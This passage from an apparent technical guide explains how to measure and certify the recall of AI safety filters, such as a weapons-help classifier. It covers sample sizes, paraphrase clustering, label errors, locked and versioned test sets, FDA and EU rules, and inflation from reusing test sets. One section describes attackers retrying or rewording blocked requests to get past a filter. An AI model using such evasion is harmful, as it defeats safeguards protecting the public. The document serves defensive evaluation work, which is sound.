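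One of the mail classifiers flags about 4% of messages, with a precision of 79% and a recall of 67%. The best plan for measuring both to within five points over-samples flagged messages by a factor of 1.5 and requires labeling 307 flagged and 4,410 unflagged messages. A classifier that flags almost a third of messages needs only 447 labels in total for the same accuracy.

If the weapons filter in the example above has 95% recall and 90% precision, the formula gives a split of one flagged request to about 440 unflagged ones for labelling. Webber suggests one to four, but for a collection in which the search had retrieved a tenth of the documents. The share of labels needed for unflagged requests grows as positives get rarer and the filter gets better. But the formula, from Shang and colleagues, is a normal approximation, and they warn that it needs at least five or ten examples in every cell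 of the table. Here, finding five misses would take a sample of more than 100,000 unflagged requests, so the formula is more useful for monitoring a mediocre classifier than for certifying a very good one.

### Near copies and the design effect

Because natural positives are hard to collect, many teams write a few themselves and generate variants of each. Suppose experts write 30 requests for weapons help, called seeds, and a language model paraphrases each one ten times. The test set would then have 300 positives, but a filter that misses one paraphrase will probably miss others from the same seed.

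Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ. It is 0 if paraphrases of one seed are no more alike in their results than paraphrases of different seeds, and 1 if they always get the same result. If a filter misses 5% of positives and ρ is 0.5, then after it misses one paraphrase, the chance that it misses another from the same seed is 52.5%.

The variance of a sum of m independent results is m times the variance of one result. If the results are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ times that variance, so the total grows by the factor

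1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by it gives the effective sample size. For ten paraphrases and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 5.5, and 300 positives are worth about 55.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective positives out of 300 | Recall supported if the filter misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 98.1% |
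| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 90.5% |

Adding more paraphrases of the same seeds barely increases the effective size. With 1,000 per seed and ρ = 0.5, the file has 30,000 positives but an effective size just under 60. Thirty new seeds with a single version each would add 30 to it.

Developers rarely know ρ. They can estimate it on a development set where the filter misses some positives, but a test without misses gives no information about it. Assuming ρ = 1 and counting seeds is safe. A team that keeps one randomly chosen version of each seed can use the exact bound unchanged.

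Natural data also contain clusters. One persistent user may send 50 versions of the same request, and a random sample of conversations from a single week may include many of them.

### Seeds and rows in a medical test set

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a dataset with far more rows than distinct phrases. Bayizere set out to build a classifier that sorts patients' own Kinyarwanda descriptions of their symptoms as critical, urgent or routine. The specification called for a million examples, and a program produced them in 130 seconds by wrapping each written phrase in interchangeable greetings, time expressions and closing lines. One sentence about a fever with a rash appears in 446 rows that differ only in this wrapping.

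The rebuilt Kinyarwanda corpus has 330,000 rows but only 165 distinct phrases. The same specification required at least 3,000 distinct phrases per language and allowed at most 50 rows from each, so adding rows without new phrases could not make the corpus acceptable. It needed another 2,835 phrases to meet the minimum, or 19,835 to supply a million acceptable rows. Bayizere estimates that clinicians would need 660 to 990 hours to write the 19,835, at two or three minutes each, and a target stated in rows did not account for that work.

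The test set was even less varied, with 17,942 rows that came from nine sentences, four of which described critical cases. If each sentence counts as one independent trial, a classifier that caught every critical row would have four successes out of four, which would support a recall claim of only 47%. The project's release check counts sentences, and there were too few for it to report any result.

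Bayizere also calculated that a proper test set would need 365 critical examples in each language to show a recall of at least 91% on critical cases, with 80% power and an assumed true recall of 95%. This calculation uses a two-sided 95% interval. A one-sided bound would need about a quarter fewer examples, but the assumed true recall affects the required number far more than the choice of interval does.

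| True recall assumed | Critical examples needed to show 91% |
|---|---|
| 97% | 145 |
| 95% | 365 |
| 93% | 1,535 |

These numbers are for independent examples. Bayizere did not estimate ρ, so he calls them a minimum. For example, with ten rows per seed and ρ = 0.5, the 365 would become about 2,000 rows from 200 seeds. With ρ = 1, the test set would need 365 seeds, regardless of the number of rows per seed.

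The only requirement in an early version of the release check was 95% recall on critical cases, with no limit on false positives. One model passed with 97.5% recall while labelling 7,633 of 7,793 urgent rows as critical.

Counting seeds can be too strict. Bayizere notes that the argument for counting seeds holds when a program only rearranges fixed wrapping around a phrase, but fails when it changes the syntax or content. Capitalising the text changed the urgency predicted by the project's own model for 31.5% of 200 inputs, and a single typing error changed it for 21%. Variants of one sentence therefore do not always get the same result from this model, so ρ is below 1. The variants are worth including to test robustness, although they provide no evidence about illnesses that the nine sentences leave out.

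Counting seeds also requires a record of where each example came from, since software that compares wording can miss that two examples share a seed. The corpus describes the fever and rash once in the first person and once in the third. The two versions have a word overlap of 0.40, below the project's duplicate-check threshold of 0.85, so only the author's notes identify them as one case.

### Wrong labels

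If some of the "positives" in a test set are harmless, a good filter will let them through and the test will count them as misses. If 5% of the positives are mislabeled this way, a perfect filter that flags nothing harmless has a measured recall of 95%, so its lower bound can never support the 95% claim. A single wrong label can make a perfect filter fail the zero-miss test, and seven can make it fail the 234-positive test. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true recall of 98% will have a measured recall of about 97%, and its chance of passing the larger test falls from 81% to about 44%.

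The opposite error, labelling a true positive as a negative, can inflate measured recall. Suppose the filter misses 10 of 250 true positives, and the labellers overlook five of those 10 because they are hard to recognise. The five then count as correct negatives. Measured recall rises from 96% to 98%, and the lower bound from about 93% to about 96%, so the filter passes a test it should have failed.

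Wrong labels distort recall estimates most in a sample of unflagged requests, because nearly all of those requests are harmless. Webber warns that even a low rate of false "relevant" labels can hugely inflate the estimated number of missed documents. If reviewers mistake one harmless request in 1,000 for a positive, the 999,000 unflagged requests appear to contain about 1,000 misses, and a filter that caught all 900 positives appears to have a recall of 47%. A second expert should therefore check every apparent positive in that sample.

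Hands and colleagues measured how inaccurate routine labels can be. A single specialist had sorted most of the registry's reports quickly, under instructions to keep anything that might be a cancer. For the audit, two other specialists independently reread 600 reports, half of them labelled positive, and a third settled their disagreements. The auditors judged 39.8% of the reports positive, so at least 61 of the 300 labelled positives were negative by their standard, which considered only the text of the single report. The classifier had agreed with almost all of the original labels, so its recall of 99.7% partly reflects how well it had learned the first specialist's habit of keeping any report that might be a cancer.

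The audit was blinded and covered both classes, as it should. Many developers recheck only the filter's misses. Each correction then removes a miss, so measured recall can only go up, while wrong labels that match the filter's output go uncorrected.

Language models now do much of this labelling, and their labels vary too. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small language models and had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge whether each response refused, partly complied or complied. Even when two responses were character-for-character identical, the judge gave them different labels in 0.44% of pairs from one model and 3.61% from another. An error of 3.61% is too large to ignore for a claim that tolerates a 5% miss rate. The judge ran at a setting that allows randomness in its answers, and a less random setting would probably reduce the noise.

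### Classifiers that vary between runs

A filter built on a language model may flag a request on one run and let it through on the next. Larsen ran every request 20 times, using four randomness settings and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict. Even at the setting that should remove randomness, 5% to 12% did, partly because of noise in the judge. These figures show that the problem exists, but they cover refusals by models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and don't measure how large it is for a dedicated filter.

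One run per positive is enough for a recall claim, because recall is an average over many requests. If developers run each positive once, with the settings they will use in the product, the results are still independent trials and the exact bound applies as before. Larsen concludes that one run per request is too few, which is right for a verdict on a particular request. For one model, a single run agreed with the majority of its 20 runs only 92.5% of the time.

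Repeated runs of one positive are dependent, like paraphrases. At ρ = 0.5, 100 positives with five runs each count as about 167 independent positives, not 500. Developers also have to fix the number of runs beforehand. If a filter catches each positive on 90% of runs and developers rerun every miss once, its recall will appear to be 99%.

### Synthetic, expert-written and natural positives

A test on independent, correctly labelled positives can still give a misleading recall figure, because recall depends on the kind of positives tested. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the requests that a language model invents and 85% of those that people send. A test on 10,000 invented requests will give a lower bound of about 98.8%. A larger sample will only bring the bound closer to 99%, the filter's recall on invented requests.

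Synthetic positives take little effort to produce and can cover combinations that no log contains, but they often sound wrong. The first version of the Kinyarwanda corpus used phrases that a non-speaker had drafted from English medical concepts. A speaker found them grammatical, but Bayizere reports that no patient would have said them. They kept English sentence structure, sounded too clinical, avoided everyday borrowed words and described symptoms too completely. Invented requests for weapons help could differ from real ones in similar ways, for example by stating a dangerous aim plainly where a real user would hide it in a long conversation. If one language model wrote both the training and the test prompts, the filter may have learned to recognise that model's style.

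Experts know which information is dangerous, so they can write positives that matter even if nobody has sent them yet. Each request takes minutes to write instead of milliseconds, and the requests reflect what the experts can imagine. They may also be less independent than they look. In Bayizere's project, writers produced English, French and Kiswahili sentences from a shared list of 2,400 cues, 100 of which were accidental repeats. A repeated cue led to the same sentence about 96% of the time. Experts who write test prompts from a common list of scenarios could repeat themselves in the same way.

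Natural positives come from the right population, at least as it was when someone collected them. But they are rare, they often contain private information, and a new product has none. Companies usually find them with an existing filter, which again hides the positives that the filter misses.

A developer will often need all of these sources and should report recall separately for each, because pooled recall depends on the mix. If a filter catches 99% of direct requests and 75% of disguised ones, its recall is 97.8% on a test set where 5% of the positives are disguised, but 94.2% in use if 20% are. Developers who know the real mix can reweight the results, but 5% of 234 positives is about 12 disguised requests, far too few for a useful bound on recall for that group.

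### Drift and attackers

The right test population for one place or year may be wrong for another. The Seattle classifier was 98.6% accurate on Seattle's reports. On the Kentucky test set, it missed 1.0% of positives and wrongly flagged 18.3% of negatives, compared with 0.3% and 9.7% for the classifier that Hands and colleagues trained locally. The Seattle classifier's miss rate is probably too low, because the unread reports it had cleared count as correct negatives. Recall also differed by cancer type. The Kentucky classifier missed about 0.01% of positives for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer, and did worst on rare cancers such as those of the tongue and gum. The same classifier would miss more positives at a hospital that specialised in these rare cancers.

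The mix of reports reaching Kentucky also changed whenever the registry added or dropped a laboratory. Shang and colleagues say the usual response is to label a fresh sample every two weeks or every month. These samples can show that a recall claim no longer holds and that its test set needs replacing.

Attackers change the population on purpose. Someone who wants weapons help can see that the filter blocked a request and try another wording, whereas a sick patient's scan stays the same after a classifier reads it. If attempts were independent and a filter caught 95% of them, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better-than-even chance of getting one through. Larsen found that repeated attempts can also succeed without rewording. Among the requests a model had complied with at least once in 20 runs, the median expected number of tries until it complied was two.

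A real attacker also learns from each failure and may publish a method that works. Publication might raise that method's share of positives from one in 10,000 to half. If the filter misses every request that uses the method, recall falls from about 95% to less than 50%, even with the same filter and test set. A bound computed from a sample applies only to the population the sample came from, which in this case included almost no examples of the new attack. Developers can hire people to attack the filter and add what they find to the test set, but this measures recall only against the attacks those people thought of.

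## What it means to lock and version a test set

Suppose the company with the weapons filter has collected 234 independent, correctly labelled positives that match real use, along with 1,940 harmless requests. That is enough to test its claim, allowing up to six misses and 12 false flags. Locking the set is meant to ensure that these examples play no part in developing the filter and that nobody changes the test after seeing the filter's results. The confidence bounds hold only if both conditions are met.

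### What locking fixes and what it withholds

A test set is locked if it meets two conditions. Before the test, its keepers have fixed everything that could change the result. Anyone who can influence the classifier also learns from the set only what written rules allow. The keepers need to fix six things.

| Fixed before the test | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Examples | Testers drop awkward positives, or add new ones until the filter passes |
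| Labels | Someone decides that a missed request was harmless after all |
| Metric | Testers start counting a partly blocked reply as a catch |
| Pass mark | The limit becomes seven misses once the filter has missed seven |
| Threshold | Developers lower it until the filter catches enough |
| Classifier version | Developers test several versions and report the best |

If the company allowed seven misses instead of six, a filter with exactly 95% recall would pass nearly 10% of the time, up from 5%.

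The metric is easy to leave vague. In a study of software that points out possible abnormalities on medical scans, a doctor's mark might count as a catch if it overlaps the tumour at all, or only if its centre lies inside. In its guidance for makers of such software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration asks them to describe and fix this rule before the evaluation starts. Under the same guidance, a change to the training data, the image processing or a single parameter may be enough to make a new version of the software.

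The keepers of a locked test set withhold its examples from developers, along with the results for individual examples and subgroups. Developers who can read the examples may train on them or write rules to match them. A list of misses reveals almost as much, because developers can add similar requests to the training data, and the filter may then catch the listed requests without improving much on others. Subgroup results reveal less, but they still show developers where to focus. If the company has made a separate claim for each language, the keepers can report only whether the filter passed as a whole, and developers can look for the weak language in the development set. If the company must know exactly what its filter missed, it can release those examples to the developers, but the examples then become development data and need to be replaced in the locked set.

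Chen and colleagues also want the people who establish the true class to be masked to the classifier's output, because seeing it may influence their judgement. They recommend writing the protocol and statistical analysis plan in advance. If the data already exist, investigators can still decide how to sample them before anyone unmasks them.

Locking a test set keeps it independent of the training data only if it was independent to begin with. As Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, even different images of the same patient are not independent, so all of a patient's images belong on the same side of the split. Randomly dividing one hospital's patients is better than dividing their images, but the two groups will still be more like each other than like patients elsewhere. Petrick and colleagues prefer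 to split by hospital, or at least by date. For the weapons filter, the company could put all of a user's requests on one side and use test requests that were made later than the training requests.

### Private, unchanged and published sets

A private test set, which outsiders cannot see, isn't necessarily locked. Keeping it private keeps the examples out of other companies' training data, but the company's own developers may still run their filter on it every week and read the misses. Anthropic's synthetic nuclear prompts were private, and the company used them to refine its classifier. A set held by an outside organisation isn't necessarily locked either, if that organisation returns detailed results whenever developers ask.

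An unchanged test set has the same examples and labels as when it was finished, so results from different years are comparable. But people may have read the set in the meantime. A public benchmark can stay unchanged for a decade while every developer in the field studies it.

Some authors publish a test set with a request not to train on it, often with an unusual string of characters that helps developers find and remove copies. This depends on developers' goodwill and on people keeping the string when they quote, translate or paraphrase the examples. The request covers only training, so a developer who obeys it can still read the examples, test 50 versions of a filter on them and keep the best. Locking a test set also means not using it to make choices during development.

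### FDA's controls on reuse

FDA accepts that suitable scans are hard to acquire, but warns that both the software and the doctors in a study can become tuned to a test set after repeated use, even unintentionally. If the manufacturer has only changed how the software displays its marks, it may reuse the old scans with a new group of doctors. If the manufacturer has retrained the algorithm or built a new one, FDA encourages newly acquired, independent cases and discourages repeated use of old ones.

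Manufacturers who still want to reuse cases should show that this does not unreasonably bias the result. FDA recommends several controls, all meant to make it unlikely that a new algorithm is tested on the same set as an earlier one. It gives individual reasons for only some of them.

The most important safeguard is a firewall between the assessment team and everyone else, especially the developers, that only summary results may cross. FDA compares this to a clinical trial in which the people who might propose changes to the protocol must not know how the treatment groups compare so far. At the weapons company, a separate team could hold the requests, run the filter itself and report only its recall and false-positive rate.

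The assessment team should also draw each test set at random from a larger database that grows over time, so that developers cannot know which cases the next test will contain. If the company has a pool of 1,000 positives and draws 234 for each test, two tests share about 55 positives on average. If the pool has doubled by the second draw, they share about 27.

Random draws alone would let some positives come up repeatedly, so FDA recommends a small fixed limit on how many times anyone can use a case. Each use may reveal something about the case, and setting the limit in advance stops a company from running one more test after a disappointing result. FDA doesn't give a number. With a limit of three uses, a pool of 1,000 positives could supply at most 12 tests of 234 positives each, so the company would know early when it needed to collect more.

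Manufacturers should retire scans from outdated equipment or procedures because these no longer represent current practice. This is meant to keep the test set close to real use, not to address leaks. A chat company would similarly retire requests that users no longer send, even if its developers had never seen those requests.

An access log records who used the data, under what conditions and with what summary result. The log makes the limit on uses enforceable. It is also part of an audit trail that FDA wants, which should show that no cases leaked between the training and test sets, that the manufacturer finalized the algorithm before the test, and how often the manufacturer has tested other algorithms on the same cases. The trail has to include unreported results, because otherwise a manufacturer could run many tests and show FDA only the one that went well.

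The FDA also recommends new doctors for each study, since doctors may remember scans. A filter that runs without human readers does not need this control.

Finally, manufacturers should report results separately for cases used in earlier tests and for new cases. Better results on the used cases suggest tuning, but this check has limited power in a small set. Suppose half of the 234 positives are new, and the filter misses one of the 117 used positives and five of the 117 new ones. Recall is 99.1% on the used half and 95.7% on the new half, but chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the used half about one time in nine. FDA acknowledges that the confidence intervals for the two parts will be wider. The new positives still give an estimate that tuning to earlier tests hasn't inflated, though it is less precise. With five misses in 117, the lower bound on recall is about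 91%.

These controls are recommendations, and they limit the damage from reuse but don't measure how much remains. Even a perfect firewall lets through summary results that developers can use to choose between versions. Testing on new cases after retraining, as FDA prefers, is therefore safer when a company can afford it.

### What the law asks of test data

A manufacturer that expects to retrain its device regularly can ask FDA to authorise the changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan, and then release each update that follows the plan without a new application. In the December 2024 text of its final guidance on these plans, FDA defines test data as data that are "never shown to the algorithm during training". Test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from several sites. FDA also asks manufacturers to sequester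 test data, meaning that they have no access to the data for development.

Here FDA asks manufacturers who plan to use test data repeatedly how they will prevent bias from learning substantial information about the data and the results, but it lists no limit on uses. This leaves more freedom than the radiology guidance, though the answers can acquire legal force as part of an authorised plan. FDA's guidance here is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan, for example by giving developers access to test data it promised to keep from them, will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which US law prohibits.

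One provision of the guidance could weaken a locked test. If an update fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update, unless an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. In that case, it may test again. Retesting is reasonable after a broken scanner or a corrupted file. But manufacturers have more reason to investigate a failure than a success, so they should define in advance which faults would justify another test.

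FDA issued the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled*, in August 2025. According to the consultancy StarFish Medical, it still requires a plan to cover how the manufacturer will sequester new test data.

The EU AI Act covers access in less detail. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, distinguish validation data, which developers use for tuning, from testing data, which they use for "an independent evaluation" before a system goes on the market. The Act doesn't define "independent". For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 10* requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Even after the July 2026 amendments, Article 10 has no rule on who may see the data or how often a company may use them. Article 9, which Eduverse's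 *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reprints, requires companies to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". So a company must set its metric and pass mark before testing, but these articles don't expressly stop it from testing 50 versions of a system on the same examples.

### Identifiers, checksums and the change log

A locked test set still has to change over time, as its maintainers correct labels, remove old requests and add new ones. Each change can alter measured recall, so they give each version its own number and report that number with every result.

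A checksum is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone changes a single character of the file. The company can publish the checksum before the test without revealing any requests, and an auditor can later confirm that the tested file is the one the company committed to. The file should contain the labels and scoring rules as well as the requests. Publishing one checksum for the whole file is safer than publishing one per request, because someone who guessed a request's exact wording could use its checksum to confirm that it was in the set. A checksum proves only that the file is unchanged, so the company still needs the access log to show who has read it.

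The change log records what the keepers changed, when, why and who approved it. It must also show how many times each example has been used, since FDA likewise limits the use of each case. Otherwise a company could replace ten positives, call the result version 2 and treat the other 224 as unused.

Results from different versions are not directly comparable. Suppose the old filter caught 229 of 234 positives on version 1, and the new filter catches 225 of 234 on version 2. The new filter appears to be worse, but version 2 may be harder. The company can compare the two filters by running the old one on version 2 as well.

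| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 97.9% | 93.2% |
| New filter | Not run | 96.2% |

The new filter does three percentage points better than the old one on the new, harder set, but that doesn't show that its recall is above 95%. It fails the test for 95% recall because it missed nine positives and the limit is six.

To make this comparison, the company has to keep the old filter working, along with its threshold and any language model it depends on. The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. Comparing only with the most recent version could hide a slow decline. If each update is allowed to lose half a percentage point of recall, six updates can take a filter from 98% to 95% without any of them failing the comparison.

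### Correcting labels only where the filter was wrong

After a failed test, it seems natural to check whether the filter or the label was at fault. Suppose the filter misses nine of the 234 positives. Reviewers read the nine requests and correctly conclude that four are harmless. The filter now has five misses among 230 positives, so it passes.

Every correction was right, but rechecking only the misses still biases the result in the filter's favor, because it leaves out the corrections in the last two rows of this table, which would count against the filter.

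| Original label | Filter's verdict | Effect of correcting a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Lets through | Removes a miss |
| Harmless | Flags | Removes a false flag and adds a catch |
| Positive | Flags | Removes a catch and adds a false flag |
| Harmless | Lets through | Adds a miss |

Suppose the 1,940 requests labeled harmless include five real positives that the filter let through. Correcting those labels as well gives ten misses among 235 positives, or 95.7% recall, compared with 96.2% under the original labels and 97.8% after the selective corrections.

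Reviewers may also excuse too many misses. If they dismiss one genuine miss in five as debatable and the limit stays at six misses, a filter with exactly 95% recall passes about 17% of the time.

The remedy is for reviewers who cannot see how the filter classified each request to recheck the whole set, which is feasible for 2,174 requests. In a larger set, they can recheck a random sample from each of the four groups and use it to estimate the corrected recall. The keepers then issue the corrected labels as a new version and rescore every filter on it. The outcome of the original test should still depend on the original result.

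Blind review does not remove errors that the filter and the labellers both make. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in their reference labels are positively correlated with the device's errors.

### A new definition of a positive

Sometimes the labels change because the policy has changed. Suppose the company decides that requests about spreading radioactive material now count as requests for weapons help. The old labels were correct under the old policy, so the result based on them is still valid for the original claim. A claim under the new policy is about a different population and needs a new version of the set.

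The company has to relabel the existing requests under the new policy, but that may not be enough, because pooled recall depends on the mix of positives. If the new kind of positive makes up a fifth of all positives in actual use, the set needs about 58 of them alongside the 234 old ones. If the reviewers find only 12 among the 1,940 formerly harmless requests, the company has to collect more.

The company should also rescore the old filter under the new labels. Otherwise users may blame the next filter for a drop in recall that came from the wider policy. If the requests are the same and the keepers have stored the old filter's verdicts, they don't need to run that filter again.

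Whether the set remains locked depends on how the policy changed. Policy writers like to illustrate a new rule with real requests, and if they take these from the test set, developers will read them. A greater danger is that the company rewrites the policy because of the test results. If the filter misses many requests disguised as fiction and the company then decides that fiction doesn't count as a violation, recall goes up without any change to the filter. There may be good reasons for that decision, but the company made it after seeing the misses, so it needs fresh examples to support a recall claim under the new policy.

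### Setting the threshold on the locked positives

Locking requires a fixed threshold, but under strict conditions the company can use the locked positives to set it. The company must decide beforehand how many misses to allow, here six out of 234. The assessment team then runs the filter, ranks the positives by score and sets the threshold just below the seventh-lowest score. The filter misses exactly six positives, and the company can still claim at least 95% recall with 95% confidence.

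The exact bound is unchanged because the calculation is the same as for a filter with a fixed threshold and exactly 95% recall. There is a score that exactly 5% of all positives in use would fall below. The filter's true recall is less than 95% only if the team has put the threshold above that score, which happens only if at most six of the 234 sampled positives fall below it. Each has a 5% chance of doing so, and the probability of six or fewer is just under 5%.

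The team must take the number of allowed misses from the exact calculation, since a measured recall of 95% is not enough. It also cannot look at the scores and then pick the number that gives the most favorable result, because the bound assumes the number did not depend on the sample.

Tied scores can also make it impossible to set a threshold that produces exactly six misses. If a language model rates each request from 1 to 10, for example, dozens of positives may share a score. The team then has to set the threshold low enough to flag the whole tied group, which leaves fewer than six misses. The claim of 95% recall remains valid, but the filter will flag more harmless requests than it would with finer scores.

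No filter can fail on recall under this procedure, so the false-positive rate decides whether a filter passes. The team must measure that rate on harmless requests that were not used to set the threshold, and cannot move the threshold afterwards. The filter fails if it flags more than 12 of the 1,940 requests.

With a fixed threshold, a filter that falls short on either half of the claim passes at most 5% of the time. If the threshold is set on the positives, there is a 5% risk that recall is too low and another 5% risk that a filter with too many false positives passes, so the total risk can be as high as 10%. To keep the total to 5%, the company can show each half with 97.5% confidence, which requires a larger set or fewer allowed errors.

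## Why a reused test set gives inflated results

Suppose the weapons filter misses nine of the 234 positives in its first locked test and fails. The developers work on it for a month, and the keepers run the new version on the same requests. It misses five and passes. The formula gives the same lower bound as it would for five misses on fresh requests, but that bound is less reliable because the developers built the new version knowing the first result.

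### The independence argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A lower confidence bound holds only if the developers chose the filter independently of the test examples.
2. Every result that reaches the developers carries some information about those examples.
3. The developers act on the results.
4. Later filters therefore depend on the test examples, and the bound no longer holds for them.

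The 5% risk of overstating recall applies to one fixed filter tested on a random draw of positives, not to a filter that changes with the draw. In the extreme case, the filter is a list of the 234 test positives and flags only exact matches. It catches all 234, which gives a lower bound of 98.7%, but its true recall is close to zero. Another draw would produce another list and another perfect result, so the bound would be wrong every time instead of 5% of the time. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) set the same condition for the ordinary use of a holdout set (a test set kept out of training) in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

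The second and third premises describe how people develop software. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, write the process as a formula:

next classifier = U(current classifier, development data, training data, g, outside events).

Here U stands for the developers' way of working, and g is the feedback they get from running the current classifier on the test set. The test set enters the formula only through g. If g is empty, the next classifier is as independent of the test set as the first one was, but it becomes dependent if g is even a single number and the developers use it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) makes this point about machine-learning competitions, where a team may refine its approach after a good score or try something else after a poor one. Either response makes the next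 model depend on the holdout data.

This can happen even if nobody cheats or sees a test example. Once the set is reused, the calculation no longer limits the risk of overstating recall, although the second filter may still be good and its bound isn't necessarily too high. Recall is usually overstated rather than understated because developers keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes help only on this test set.

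### Choosing the best of several versions

Testing many versions of a filter on the same set and reporting the best result inflates measured recall. Suppose developers build 20 filters, each with a true recall of 90%, and test them all on the same 100 positives. If the filters' misses are independent of each other, their measured recalls will have a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 95% on average. The top filter scored higher only by luck, so on 100 new positives it would miss about ten, like the others.

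Reusing a test set also inflates results when a filter has to reach a pass mark. A filter with a true recall of exactly 95% passes the 59-positive zero-miss test about 5% of the time. If the developers test 20 variants with that recall and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The developers would then publish a result of 59 out of 59 "with 95% confidence", and a reader who did not know about the other 19 variants could not tell that anything was wrong.

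| Versions tested | Average measured recall of the best, if each has a true recall of 90% (100 positives) | Chance that at least one passes the zero-miss test, if each has a true recall of 95% (59 positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 22% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 63% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 99% |

A larger test does not solve the problem for a filter with exactly 95% recall. Such a filter also has a 5% chance of passing the test with 234 positives and six allowed misses, so its chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts is again about 64%.

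Inflation is worst when the versions' misses are independent. Versions of one filter usually share most of their training data and miss many of the same positives. If the correlation between the misses of any two versions is 0.8, the best of 20 gains only two or three points from luck, compared with five if the misses are independent. If all 20 miss the same positives, the best gains nothing from luck.

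Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing by score helps somewhat. Suppose the true recalls of the 20 filters vary around 90% with a standard deviation of one point, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of three points. Because variances add, true differences account for a tenth of the total variance, so about a tenth of the winner's lead over the average is real. A winner with a measured recall of 95% or 96% would have a true recall between 90% and 91%. The developers were right to pick it, but they need another test set to measure its recall accurately.

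Developers make many such choices without thinking of them as tests. Dwork and colleagues list tuning a model's settings, selecting input variables and deciding when to stop training. If developers use the test set to make any of these choices, every option they compare counts as a version, including those they quickly reject.

### Patching individual misses

A single round of feedback can also inflate results if the developers see which positives the filter missed. Suppose a filter with a true recall of 90% misses ten of 100 test positives. The developers read the ten requests and patch the filter until it catches them all. The patches also fix a fifth of the filter's misses outside the test set. Measured recall is now 100%, but true recall has risen only to 92%.

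The lower-bound formula gives 97.0% for a result of 100 out of 100. But the patched filter would miss about eight of 100 fresh positives, and it would repeat its perfect result in only about one of every 4,000 such tests.

If a classifier's recall was R before patching and the patches fix a share s of similar misses, its true recall after patching is R + s(1 − R). The developers want to know s, but the old test set gives the same result whatever s is.

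| Share of similar misses that the patches fix | Measured recall after patching | True recall after patching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| A fifth | 100% | 92% |
| Half | 100% | 95% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

How much of the weakness a patch fixes depends on the kind of patch. If developers add the ten exact wordings to a blocklist, they fix almost nothing else. If they notice that six of the ten requests were disguised as fiction and collect hundreds of new fictional requests for training, they may fix a large part of the weakness. That is good engineering, but developers can measure how well the repair worked only on positives that played no part in it.

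Hubis and colleagues describe normal development as reading the errors, sorting them into types and trying a fix. In the system they built to manage this process, developers do this work on the development set and get only coarse signals from the test set, which stays encrypted.

### Combining classifiers by their scores

Even if developers see only overall scores, they can raise measured accuracy far above what picking the best version would achieve. For example, 500 classifiers could each flip a coin for every request in a test set of 500 positives and 500 harmless requests. (A program can simulate the coin flip by computing a random-looking but repeatable verdict from the text.) Each classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, but their measured accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

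The developers submit all 500 classifiers and look only at whether each one scores above or below 50%. They invert each classifier that scored below 50%, so that it flags what it used to let through and lets through what it used to flag. Each classifier is then right on more than half of the test examples, 51.3% on average. The final classifier takes a majority vote of the 500 and is about 71% accurate on the test set. As a safety filter, it seems to have 71% recall at a 29% false-positive rate. On new requests both rates are 50%, because a majority vote of random guesses is also random.

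| Coin-flip classifiers scored | Measured accuracy of the single best | Measured accuracy of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 54.8% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 50% |

The vote works because each score contains a little information about the 1,000 labels. A classifier that scored above half agrees with the true labels slightly more often than not, so its prediction for each test example is a weak hint about the correct label. A single hint is almost worthless, but the vote combines 500 of them into a stronger one. Only the final classifier is adaptive, since the developers could have written the 500 coin-flip classifiers before seeing any score.

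Hardt and Recht describe a version of this procedure that drops the classifiers that score below half instead of inverting them. With 500 classifiers, it would reach about 65.5%, because it uses only half the hints. They point out that the procedure resembles ensembling, the common technique of combining several models into one. A team that tries many small changes, keeps those that improve the test score and merges them into the next release is unintentionally doing something similar.

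### Freedman's paradox and a careful analyst

The statistician David Freedman showed the danger of this kind of selection in 1983, in a simulation of what is now called Freedman's paradox. He generated random data in which no variable was related to the outcome, picked the variables that nevertheless looked significant, and fitted a second regression to the same data using only those. The second regression showed significant relationships that did not exist. According to *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010), his data had 100 rows and 51 columns. With one column as the outcome, that leaves 50 candidate variables, and at the usual 5% cutoff two or three of them would look significant by chance. The significance tests in the second regression don't account for the variables that were discarded.

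Hardt illustrates the paradox with a study of diet and blood pressure. Researchers record people's intake of hundreds of foods, select the foods that correlate with blood pressure, fit a model to those, and calculate a p-value with a textbook formula. The formula doesn't account for the selection, or for the other analyses the researchers would have run if the data had looked different.

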